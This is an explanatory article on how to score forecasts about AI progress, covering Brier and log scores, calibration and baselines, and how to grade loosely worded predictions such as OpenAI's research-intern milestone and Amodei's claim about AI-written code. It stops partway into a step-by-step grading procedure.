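# Scoring AI Forecasts: Calibration, Track Records and Chained Predictions

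## What is a forecast score, and what does calibration mean?

Forecast scoring compares the probabilities people state with what later happens, and turns the comparison into a number. The methods come mostly from meteorology, where by 1950 forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade their predictions. Forecasting platforms, intelligence agencies and AI researchers now use the same methods. Forecasts about AI usually concern when defined achievements, called milestones, will be reached. Company heads, researchers, forecasting panels and members of the public have all predicted dates for milestones, and many of those dates have passed.

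A scorable forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule, which is a rule for deciding what happened. The remark that AI will soon be good at mathematics is too vague to score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, mention a more specific question: whether an AI would get at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Users of the prediction platform Manifold Markets had been betting on it since May 2023. The question gives the event and the deadline, and each user supplies a probability. The resolution rule must settle the remaining details, such as whether the AI has to keep to the contest's time limits and whose marking counts.

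### The Brier score and the log score

The most common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system": working out which forecast would earn a good grade, and issuing that one in place of the one they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is

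Brier score = (q − o)²

where q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it fails. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For a set of questions, scorers take the average.

Brier himself added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. Some authors still do this, so readers need to check which scale an unfamiliar source uses.

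The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(q) if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

Under the log score, the same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores −0.69 either way. Scores closer to zero are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, a 2025 review, notes that some of the literature treats higher scores as better and some treats lower scores as better, and many writers drop the minus sign from the log score. Forecasts of a date or a quantity need an extension of the Brier score called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over every possible deadline.

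### Why a proper rule rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but is free to state some other number, q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails and the score is q². The score to expect is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is the expected penalty for reporting a probability q that differs from the forecaster's belief p, and it is zero only when q equals p. Bröcker (2018), in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression*, uses this squared gap to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if they always expect a worse score when they misreport.

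Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.30. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value worsens from −0.61 for saying 70% to −0.76 for saying 90%.

A plain count of hits gives no such incentive. A forecaster scores a hit whenever the side they gave more than 50% comes true, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.7 hits whether they say 51%, 70% or 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes the hit count as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters can't raise their expected score by lying but can misstate their degree of confidence without lowering it. A hit count also reveals little about forecasts of rare events, since a forecaster can say "no" every time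 and be right nearly every time.

Another, worse method scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with higher being better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from honestly saying 70%, but 0.70 from saying 100%, so this linear rule rewards exaggeration.

Even a strictly proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only when forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest with a prize for first place, they want the best chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the 2024 presidential election is a coin toss. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A contestant who assumes one candidate will win and answers every question on that basis has an even chance of a superb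 total score and an even chance of a terrible one, and is far more likely to come first than the honest forecaster. Questions about AI are correlated in a similar way because so many of them depend on how fast the underlying systems improve. Winning a single round may therefore reflect one lucky bet on the pace of progress.

### Confident errors

The Brier and log scores differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.81. At 99% the score is 0.98, and at 99.9% it is 0.998. The penalty levels off because the Brier score cannot go above 1. The corresponding log scores are −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 100% gets minus infinity, and their average log score stays there however well they forecast afterward.

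The two scores differ because the Brier score depends on how far apart two probabilities are, while the log score depends on their ratio. Moving from 99% to 99.9% is a change of less than one percentage point, but it cuts the forecast probability of failure by a factor of ten. Each factor of ten adds another 2.3 points to the log penalty if the failure happens.

Greenberg (2018) gives the best argument for the log score in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. The sum of a forecaster's log scores on independent questions is the logarithm of the probability they gave to all the outcomes occurring together. An infinite penalty therefore means that the forecaster ruled out something that happened, and so gave the full set of outcomes a probability of zero. However, Greenberg disliked the rule for the training app he was designing. One very bad answer could outweigh the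 rest of a beginner's score, and he suspected that a few such losses would discourage people from making high-confidence forecasts even when such forecasts were justified.

Questions are sometimes resolved wrongly, which is another reason for care. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If a person or program wrongly records "no" for an event that a forecaster rightly put at 99.99%, the forecaster's log score for that question is −9.2. When such errors occur, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%, whatever they believe.

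The Brier score's tolerance makes it nearly useless for comparing forecasts of unlikely events such as disasters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier penalty for this tenfold error is 0.00008, too small to notice in any average. The expected penalty on the log score is about 0.014, more than 170 times as large.

Paleka and colleagues consider a related case with 50 coin tosses and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin tosses has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. This seems right because the Brier and log scores can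 rank the same forecasters differently, and readers should be able to see when that happens.

### Calibration

Calibration rests on the idea of conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. A commuter keeps a diary for 100 working days. Rain falls on 30 of them. The train runs late on 20, and 15 of those late days are wet. Over all days the chance of a late train is 20%, but given rain it is 15 out of 30, or 50%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

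P(late | rain) = P(late and rain) / P(rain) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50

The order of the two events matters. It rained on 15 of the 20 days when the train was late, so the probability of rain given a late train is 75%. The probability of a late train given rain is just the share of wet days when the train was late, so it doesn't imply that rain causes delays.

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. To check this, an analyst groups resolved forecasts by stated probability, often in bands such as 60 to 69%, and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Plotting the observed frequency against the stated probability gives the calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below it when events happened less often than the forecaster said,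 and above it when they happened more often.

Brier's 1950 paper includes an early calibration table, covering 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain between 40 and 59%, it rained 29% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecasts were higher, so the forecasters had some skill, but their probabilities were too high throughout the upper range. Brier advised them to adjust their scale.

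A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and one question per cardinal, asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one of the five cardinals she gave 10% was elected and none of the other 95 was. Yet her forecast is more useful, and it does better under proper scoring rules, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and an average log score of −0.032 against −0.056.

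### Splitting the Brier score in three

What the second forecaster has is discrimination: her probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. The technical literature usually calls this property "resolution", which invites confusion with the resolving of questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in a fixed way. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out his formula as

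Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. It is the score of someone who states the base rate every time, so it depends on the questions rather than the forecaster. For the other two terms, forecasts are grouped by stated probability, and each group's observed frequency is the share of its events that happened. The discrimination term is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the base rate, averaged over all forecasts. The calibration error is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and its stated probability, also averaged over all forecasts.

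Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight happen. The forecaster gives ten other events a 20% chance each, and two happen. Of the 20 forecasts, 16 were on the right side of 50% and score 0.04 each. The other four score 0.64 each, so the average is 0.16.

The split gives the same answer. Ten of the 20 events happened, so the base rate is 50% and uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's observed frequency is 0.3 away from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. The stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so calibration error is zero and the score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

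Three other people answer the same 20 questions. The first sorts the events into the same two groups but says 95% and 5%. The second says 100% and 0%. The third says 50% for every event.

| Stated probabilities | Hits out of 20 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 95% and 5% | 16 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | −0.64 |
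| 100% and 0% | 16 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
| 50% throughout | 10 (reading 50% as "yes") | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The person who always says 50% is as well calibrated as the one who says 80% and 20%, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes more generally that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast, and proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts. The three people who sorted the events all have the same hit count. The Brier score ranks the one who claimed certainty ahead of the one who always said 50%, while the log score ranks the one who claimed certainty last.

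The calibration error in the 95% row is also the easier one to fix. Anyone who knew this forecaster's record could read each 95% as 80% and each 5% as 20%, which would improve the score to 0.16. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can in theory always repair calibration but cannot add discrimination. An overconfident forecaster who sorts events well may therefore be more useful than a well-calibrated one who does not. But the record must be long enough to show how much to correct, and groups of ten are much too small.

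The split is also harder to interpret for forecasts about AI, because it makes most sense when every question asks about the same kind of event, such as rain tomorrow, and the base rate means something. Merkle and Hartman studied data from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence services, whose questions ranged from elections to the spread of disease. In a set like that, which outcome counts as "yes" depends partly on how each question happens to be worded. In the worked example, suppose the organisers had asked whether each of the ten unlikely events would *fail* to happen. The forecaster's 20% becomes 80%. Now all 20 forecasts say 80%, 16 come true, and the Brier score is still 0.16. But the base rate is 80%, uncertainty is 0.16, and discrimination has dropped from 0.09 to zero, although the forecaster's knowledge hasn't changed. Merkle and Hartman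 propose averaging the components over the many ways the outcomes could be labelled. For a mixed set of AI questions, the overall Brier score is safer to quote than its discrimination term.

### Baselines and different sets of questions

A Brier score of 0.16 can only be judged against the score of a simple alternative forecast, called a baseline. In weather forecasting, the baseline is usually the historical frequency of the event. Brier's paper lists ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On the modern scale, the forecasts have an average score of 0.095, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

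Meteorologists often turn this comparison into a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score). A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

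A new AI milestone has no historical frequency to serve as a baseline, so the usual substitutes are "no change by the deadline" or an existing trend extended forward. When a capability is improving quickly, almost anyone can beat "no change", so only the trend is a serious test. Other forecasters can also serve as the baseline, as in the peer score used by the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives this score as 100 times the difference between the logarithm of a forecaster's probability and the logarithm of the other forecasters' geometric mean, a kind of average found by multiplying. Someone who gave 80% to what happened, when the others' mean was 40%, earns 69 points.

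Many comparisons of raw scores involve forecasters who answered different questions, a problem that peer scores avoid. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) points out that the Brier score assumes all forecasters face the same events. Someone who knows only the base rate can expect 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. So choosing questions with lopsided odds can improve a forecaster's expected score fivefold without any insight. Gneiting and Raftery state that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

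ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, takes its human standard from superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds reported Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems, and conceded that hardly anyone can say what such numbers mean. They proposed the Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of the average Brier score from 1 and gives the result as a percentage. Always saying 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters score 70.6%, which does not mean that they got 70.6% of the questions right. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that did not would be on the right side every time and still score only 51%.

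Kučinskas and colleagues also call the index strictly proper. A reader commenting on their post rightly doubts this, because on a single question the index reduces to the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. That makes it a poor choice for paying people by the question. The distortion should become negligible over hundreds of independent questions, so the index is reasonable for reporting a long record.

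Changing the scale does not make the questions comparable, however. The superforecasters answered theirs in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by estimating how hard each question is, subtracting that estimate from the Brier score and adding back the average difficulty. A raw score of 0.15 on a question rated 0.20, where the average is 0.10, becomes 0.05. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but cautioned that the comparison relied on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. Earlier that year, when the superforecasters still led, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected that people and machines were answering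 entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the result, but its objection is valid because any error in the difficulty estimates affects the ranking. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

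## How can a loosely worded public prediction be graded fairly?

Most public predictions about AI leave out something needed to score them, often the probability or the resolution rule. The grader has to supply the missing part, usually after learning the outcome, and the verdict can depend on that choice. OpenAI made a two-stage prediction in 2025 that illustrates the problem well, because the first date has passed and the second has not.

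### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) held a livestream in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the company's research goals. Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that "we may be totally wrong" and that the company had missed goals badly before. Pachocki's description was more demanding, with interns that would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of computing power, and a 2028 system that would complete larger research projects autonomously. In a summary on X, Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

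These statements give a rough event and a month, but no probability and no rule for deciding what happened. "Plausible" could mean 20% or 80%. If the intern arrives, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and an 80% forecast gets 0.04. The dates were also goals that OpenAI was steering its own research toward, and it could choose when to declare success, so meeting one reflects good management as much as foresight.

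On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first stage. It defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, and said that some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves out the speedup for researchers and the amount of computing power, and it adds a task length.

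The new threshold predates September, however. In March, Pachocki described the intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) as a system that could take on delegated tasks "that would take a person a few days". A podcast interviewer asked him that spring how OpenAI would know it had reached the milestone. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work on its own and how specific its instructions must be. So OpenAI had settled the main threshold about six months before the deadline, but it had not said how often the system must succeed or how much help it could have.

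### The evidence for the intern

The most quoted figure in the announcement is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and a workday is eight hours. One agent running around the clock produces three agent-workdays a day, so the ratio is equivalent to roughly one agent running continuously for each person at work. The ratio measures only running time, so hours an agent spends repeating a mistake count as much as hours it spends making a discovery.

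Even careful readers can miss the difference. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) more cautiously treated it as a measure of how much work researchers hand to agents.

OpenAI's other activity figures have the same limitation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its supply of computing power had also grown. OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind these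 measures.

The success rates are closer to what a grader needs. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks, which were grouped by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Even those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks included in the definition of an intern.

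The analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier records 50 successes, 20 failures and 30 uncertain cases. The success rate is 71% if the uncertain cases are dropped and 50% if they are counted as failures.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI graded its own work using its own definition and measurements. That justifies an outside check, but it doesn't show that the grade is wrong, and other evidence makes the grade credible. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that its AI model Claude "led" 26%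 of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

The first stage therefore looks like a hit under the March 2026 definition. Under Pachocki's original wording it remains unproven, because OpenAI supported its claim of faster research mainly with activity counts and staff impressions. In October the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a stricter version of the milestone, which required the system to be "autonomous".

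To settle the matter, an outside grader would need a sample of real research tasks that nobody had selected for success, and estimates, made before the agents started, of how long the tasks would take a human. The grader would also need a record of every intervention and results from human interns on the same tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomized comparisons of this kind, though it notes that they take far more effort than staff surveys. It also suggests tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and which actions an AI system may take without human permission. Time records would show whether researchers had stopped doing the delegated work or had replaced it with supervision. Companies could show commercially sensitive figures only to independent auditors.

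### What to fix before March 2028

The second stage is still mostly undefined. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but doesn't specify how much less. In September OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward this stage, but nobody can check that claim without a clearer definition.

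Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a researcher by how long a project the system can complete alone and how vague its instructions can be. Both can be given numbers, so they are a good place to start. It also helps to list what the milestone does not require. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), a question about "intern-level" machine learning engineering, describes a system that can turn a paper into rough working code, compare two existing algorithms, and avoid blunders such as testing a model on its own training data, but is not expected to invent new algorithms or make code run faster. The question's creator allowed himself one month to revise these criteria. The question still relied on his judgment, but traders knew roughly how he would use it.

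Another Manifold question asks whether any of several named companies will publicly trust an AI agent to manage $10 million of computing resources on its own between 1 April 2026 and 31 December 2027. The amount and dates are clear, but a company could do this without disclosing it.

A usable version of OpenAI's second stage might combine these features:

*By 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system completes at least 10 of 20 research projects chosen by an outside panel. The panel has estimated in advance that each would take a skilled researcher three months. The system receives a one-paragraph goal for each project. Staff may repair hardware but may not give technical advice. Judges who do not know whether a person or an AI system did the work decide whether each project succeeded.*

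Fixing the numbers now matters more than their exact values. The rules should also cover what happens if OpenAI refuses access, because a company that expects to fail has a reason to refuse. OpenAI should also state a probability, such as 30% or 70%, so that others can score its forecast. Altman could still warn that the company may be wrong. The predictions about the intern and the researcher should get separate verdicts because they form a short chain, in which success at the later stage depends on the earlier one.

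### Whose code, and measured how?

The event in the intern prediction was vague, whereas a prediction about programming by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a precise number for an undefined quantity. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, that he thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. ITPro quotes both statements.

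The second statement is ungradable, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. The first has a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) paraphrased him as meaning "all the code produced", while Entrepreneur wrote of code "for software engineers" and changed his "may" to "will". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled a prediction of "up to 90%" within six to nine months. Grading that version would give Amodei three extra months and count any share below 90% as a success.

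The grade for a prediction about AI's share of code depends as much on how that share is measured as on whose code is counted. Suppose that in one week an AI system writes 900 lines of throwaway scripts and 100 lines of a finished product, while human programmers write another 100 lines of the product. The AI wrote 91% of all the code but 50% of the product's code. Graders must also decide how to count a line that an AI drafted and a person rewrote.

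| Whose code | Reported AI share | Grade for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 40%, or 20 to 25% of code in production (autumn 2025) | Miss |
| Most businesses other than Anthropic | 20 to 40% (January 2026) | Miss |
| Anthropic | 90% according to Amodei, less according to Redwood Research (October 2025) | Disputed |

The figures in the first row are estimates that Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, made from industry surveys when The Information asked it to grade the prediction. Claude gave the prediction an F. The second row comes from a January 2026 article in Fortune, which judged the prediction largely true of Anthropic but not of code overall.

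The third row is a dispute about facts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei saying the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adopts what it calls the charitable reading, that the prediction concerned Anthropic alone. It measures the share by the code that programmers commit to the relevant repositories, the shared stores of a company's software. Redwood concluded that AI was not writing 90% of Anthropic's code even in October, seven months after the prediction.

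Amodei had been discussing jobs when he made the prediction, which suggests that he meant programming across the economy. On that reading he missed by a wide margin, though he was right about the direction. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now put the AI share of their new code at 75% or more. A grader should record that he got the direction right, but this does not turn the miss into a hit. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI progress overall had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a general view of progress, but it would make it almost impossible for a prediction with a window of three to six months to fail.

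The measure may also fail to capture what listeners cared about. Amodei said that teams using Claude in this way were about ten times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Amodei and Redwood could agree on the share of code written by AI and still disagree about how much it matters.

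### A hit rate without probabilities

Other forecasters specify their events well but leave out the probability. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months. Its team grades them in public a year later, never edits the original wording, and gives a reason for every verdict. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

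These percentages cannot show whether the team is calibrated, because the team stated no probabilities. It could have published the same predictions, and earned the same hit rate, at very different levels of confidence. If partial hits count as misses and the team privately gave every prediction a 50% chance, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. If it gave every prediction 80%, it would be badly overconfident and score 0.35. If it was certain every time, it would score 0.52.

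The hit rate also doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. The team reasonably argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, since most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Being right 48% of the time would be impressive if informed outsiders had given these events a 20% chance, but poor if they had given them 70%. A small panel could provide this baseline by giving its own probability for each prediction on the day the report appears.

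The success rate also depends on how much credit partial hits get. The team calls a prediction a partial hit when the direction was right but a specific condition failed, for example when the event was larger or smaller than predicted or a different company did it. Of the ten predictions from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate for that year is 20% if partial hits get no credit, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. The team grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

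Half credit also changes what a stated probability means. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of a full hit, a 40% chance of a partial hit and a 20% chance of a miss. If the grader enters a partial hit into the Brier formula as an outcome of 0.5, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60%, even though the probability of the event as worded is 40%. A reader will misunderstand the 60% unless the forecaster explains that it is an expected amount of credit.

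Dividing the prediction into several yes-or-no questions beforehand is fairer. In 2023 the State of AI team predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The team graded this a miss, but later events made that verdict outdated. Separate questions for $500 million and $1 billion, each with one-year and two-year deadlines, would have shown whether the forecast was slightly early or simply wrong.

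### Open questions and ambiguous results

Graders can be tempted to give credit for long-range predictions before the outcomes are known. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called artificial general intelligence by 2027 strikingly plausible. Two years later one reader graded eight of its predictions. The reader rated three "on track": that AI models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that computing power and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, and that investment would grow enormously. The reader judged one prediction wrong, two open, and two too early to grade.

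Reporting this as three hits and one miss would be a mistake, because "on track" means only that a trend has held so far. The trend can still break, so the grade belongs in a separate column from resolved predictions, as do interim grades for the AI 2027 scenario. The grader also left two claims off the list of eight, that AI revenue would grow to a certain size and that people would find the improvement in AI shocking. The evidence at the time was against Aschenbrenner on both, so leaving them out made the summary look better than a fuller list would have.

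The one wrong prediction shows how a verdict can depend on interpretation. Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open models were three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. The grader asked what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken the essay to mean, and marked the prediction wrong. A critic replied that the best models had remained proprietary, so the prediction was a miss but not a clear one. The grader's standard seems right, because a forecaster who can choose the meaning afterward will choose the one that came true. The grader also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting for two generations of models, would reopen the verdict.

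Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, gave probabilities for her forecasts but still found some of them difficult to grade. In January 2026 she described five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She graded them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

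Two of the 80% tasks were clear successes. AI systems solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they beat a Pokémon game about as well as a typical ten-year-old. A simple story game was a probable success. AI had not yet made a short video with a coherent plot, though it was close. Organising a child's birthday party was unclear. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought it had not happened. Of the 20% tasks, four had not happened. The fifth, writing from scratch a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, was ambiguous. AI had settled more than a dozen real open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking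 of the mathematics.

Because she gave probabilities, the effect of these choices on her score is easy to calculate. Suppose the year had ended on the day she graded. Three results were open to argument: the story game, the party and the mathematics paper. If all three are resolved in her favour, so that the first two predictions count as true and the one about the paper as false, her average Brier score is 0.10. If all three are resolved the other way, it is 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Ten forecasts are too few to tell a good forecaster from a poor one when three of the verdicts are disputed.

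Cotra's "in spirit" verdict on the paper counts against her, since she had given that event only 20%, so it is more believable than a generous reading that raises a forecaster's own score. But it still relies on her memory of what she meant, which nobody else can check. A grader can report the result under the written rule and, separately, under the forecaster's account of the rule's purpose.

Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. A record made up of the predictions that are easiest to grade may therefore overstate how quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

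### The forecaster's dilemma

Graders can also go wrong in choosing which predictions to grade. Journalists tend to look for forecasters after a dramatic event and ask who predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) showed that choosing forecasts this way can make the worst forecaster look like the best.

Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with a predictable part and a random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it, which is the best anyone could do. Another, the "extremist", knew it too but always added 2.5, which is two and a half times the quantity's standard deviation. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. For the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the good forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. Outcomes that high usually have a large random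 part, which the good forecaster could not foresee and the extremist's extra 2.5 happened to offset.

The effect is even stronger with yes-or-no questions. Suppose each of 100 possible AI breakthroughs has a 10% chance of happening within a year, and ten happen. One forecaster gave each of the 100 a 10% chance, and another gave each a 95% chance.

| Forecasts graded | Brier score for saying 10% | Brier score for saying 95% |
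|---|---|---|
| The 10 breakthroughs that happened | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Anyone who expects to be judged only on the ten successes therefore has an incentive to predict every breakthrough, whatever they believe. The opposite bias arises if critics collect only the promised breakthroughs that never came, because then someone who always says "no" will look wise.

An angry public can judge forecasters in the same way. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public, but Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. A fair assessment of a forecaster who did not warn of a disaster has to include the many similar occasions when no disaster followed.

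A grader can care most about extreme events as long as the scoring includes the cases where they did not occur. It is also safe to group forecasts by what the forecaster said, for example by checking how many of the events given a 90% chance happened. The grader should not start with the events that happened and look for who gave them 90%. For forecasts of dates or quantities, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules. A weighted version of the CRPS, for example, can give the highest thresholds more influence than others. The grader chooses the weights beforehand and applies them to every forecast, so forecasters can no longer improve their scores by predicting an extreme every time.

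### A grading procedure

A grader who starts from a person's public statements can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order.

1. Collect every prediction the person made in a chosen period, including the dull ones, from transcripts and original posts. Keep the exact words, the date and any hedges. Later revisions go in as new predictions with their own dates, so that they do not replace the old ones.

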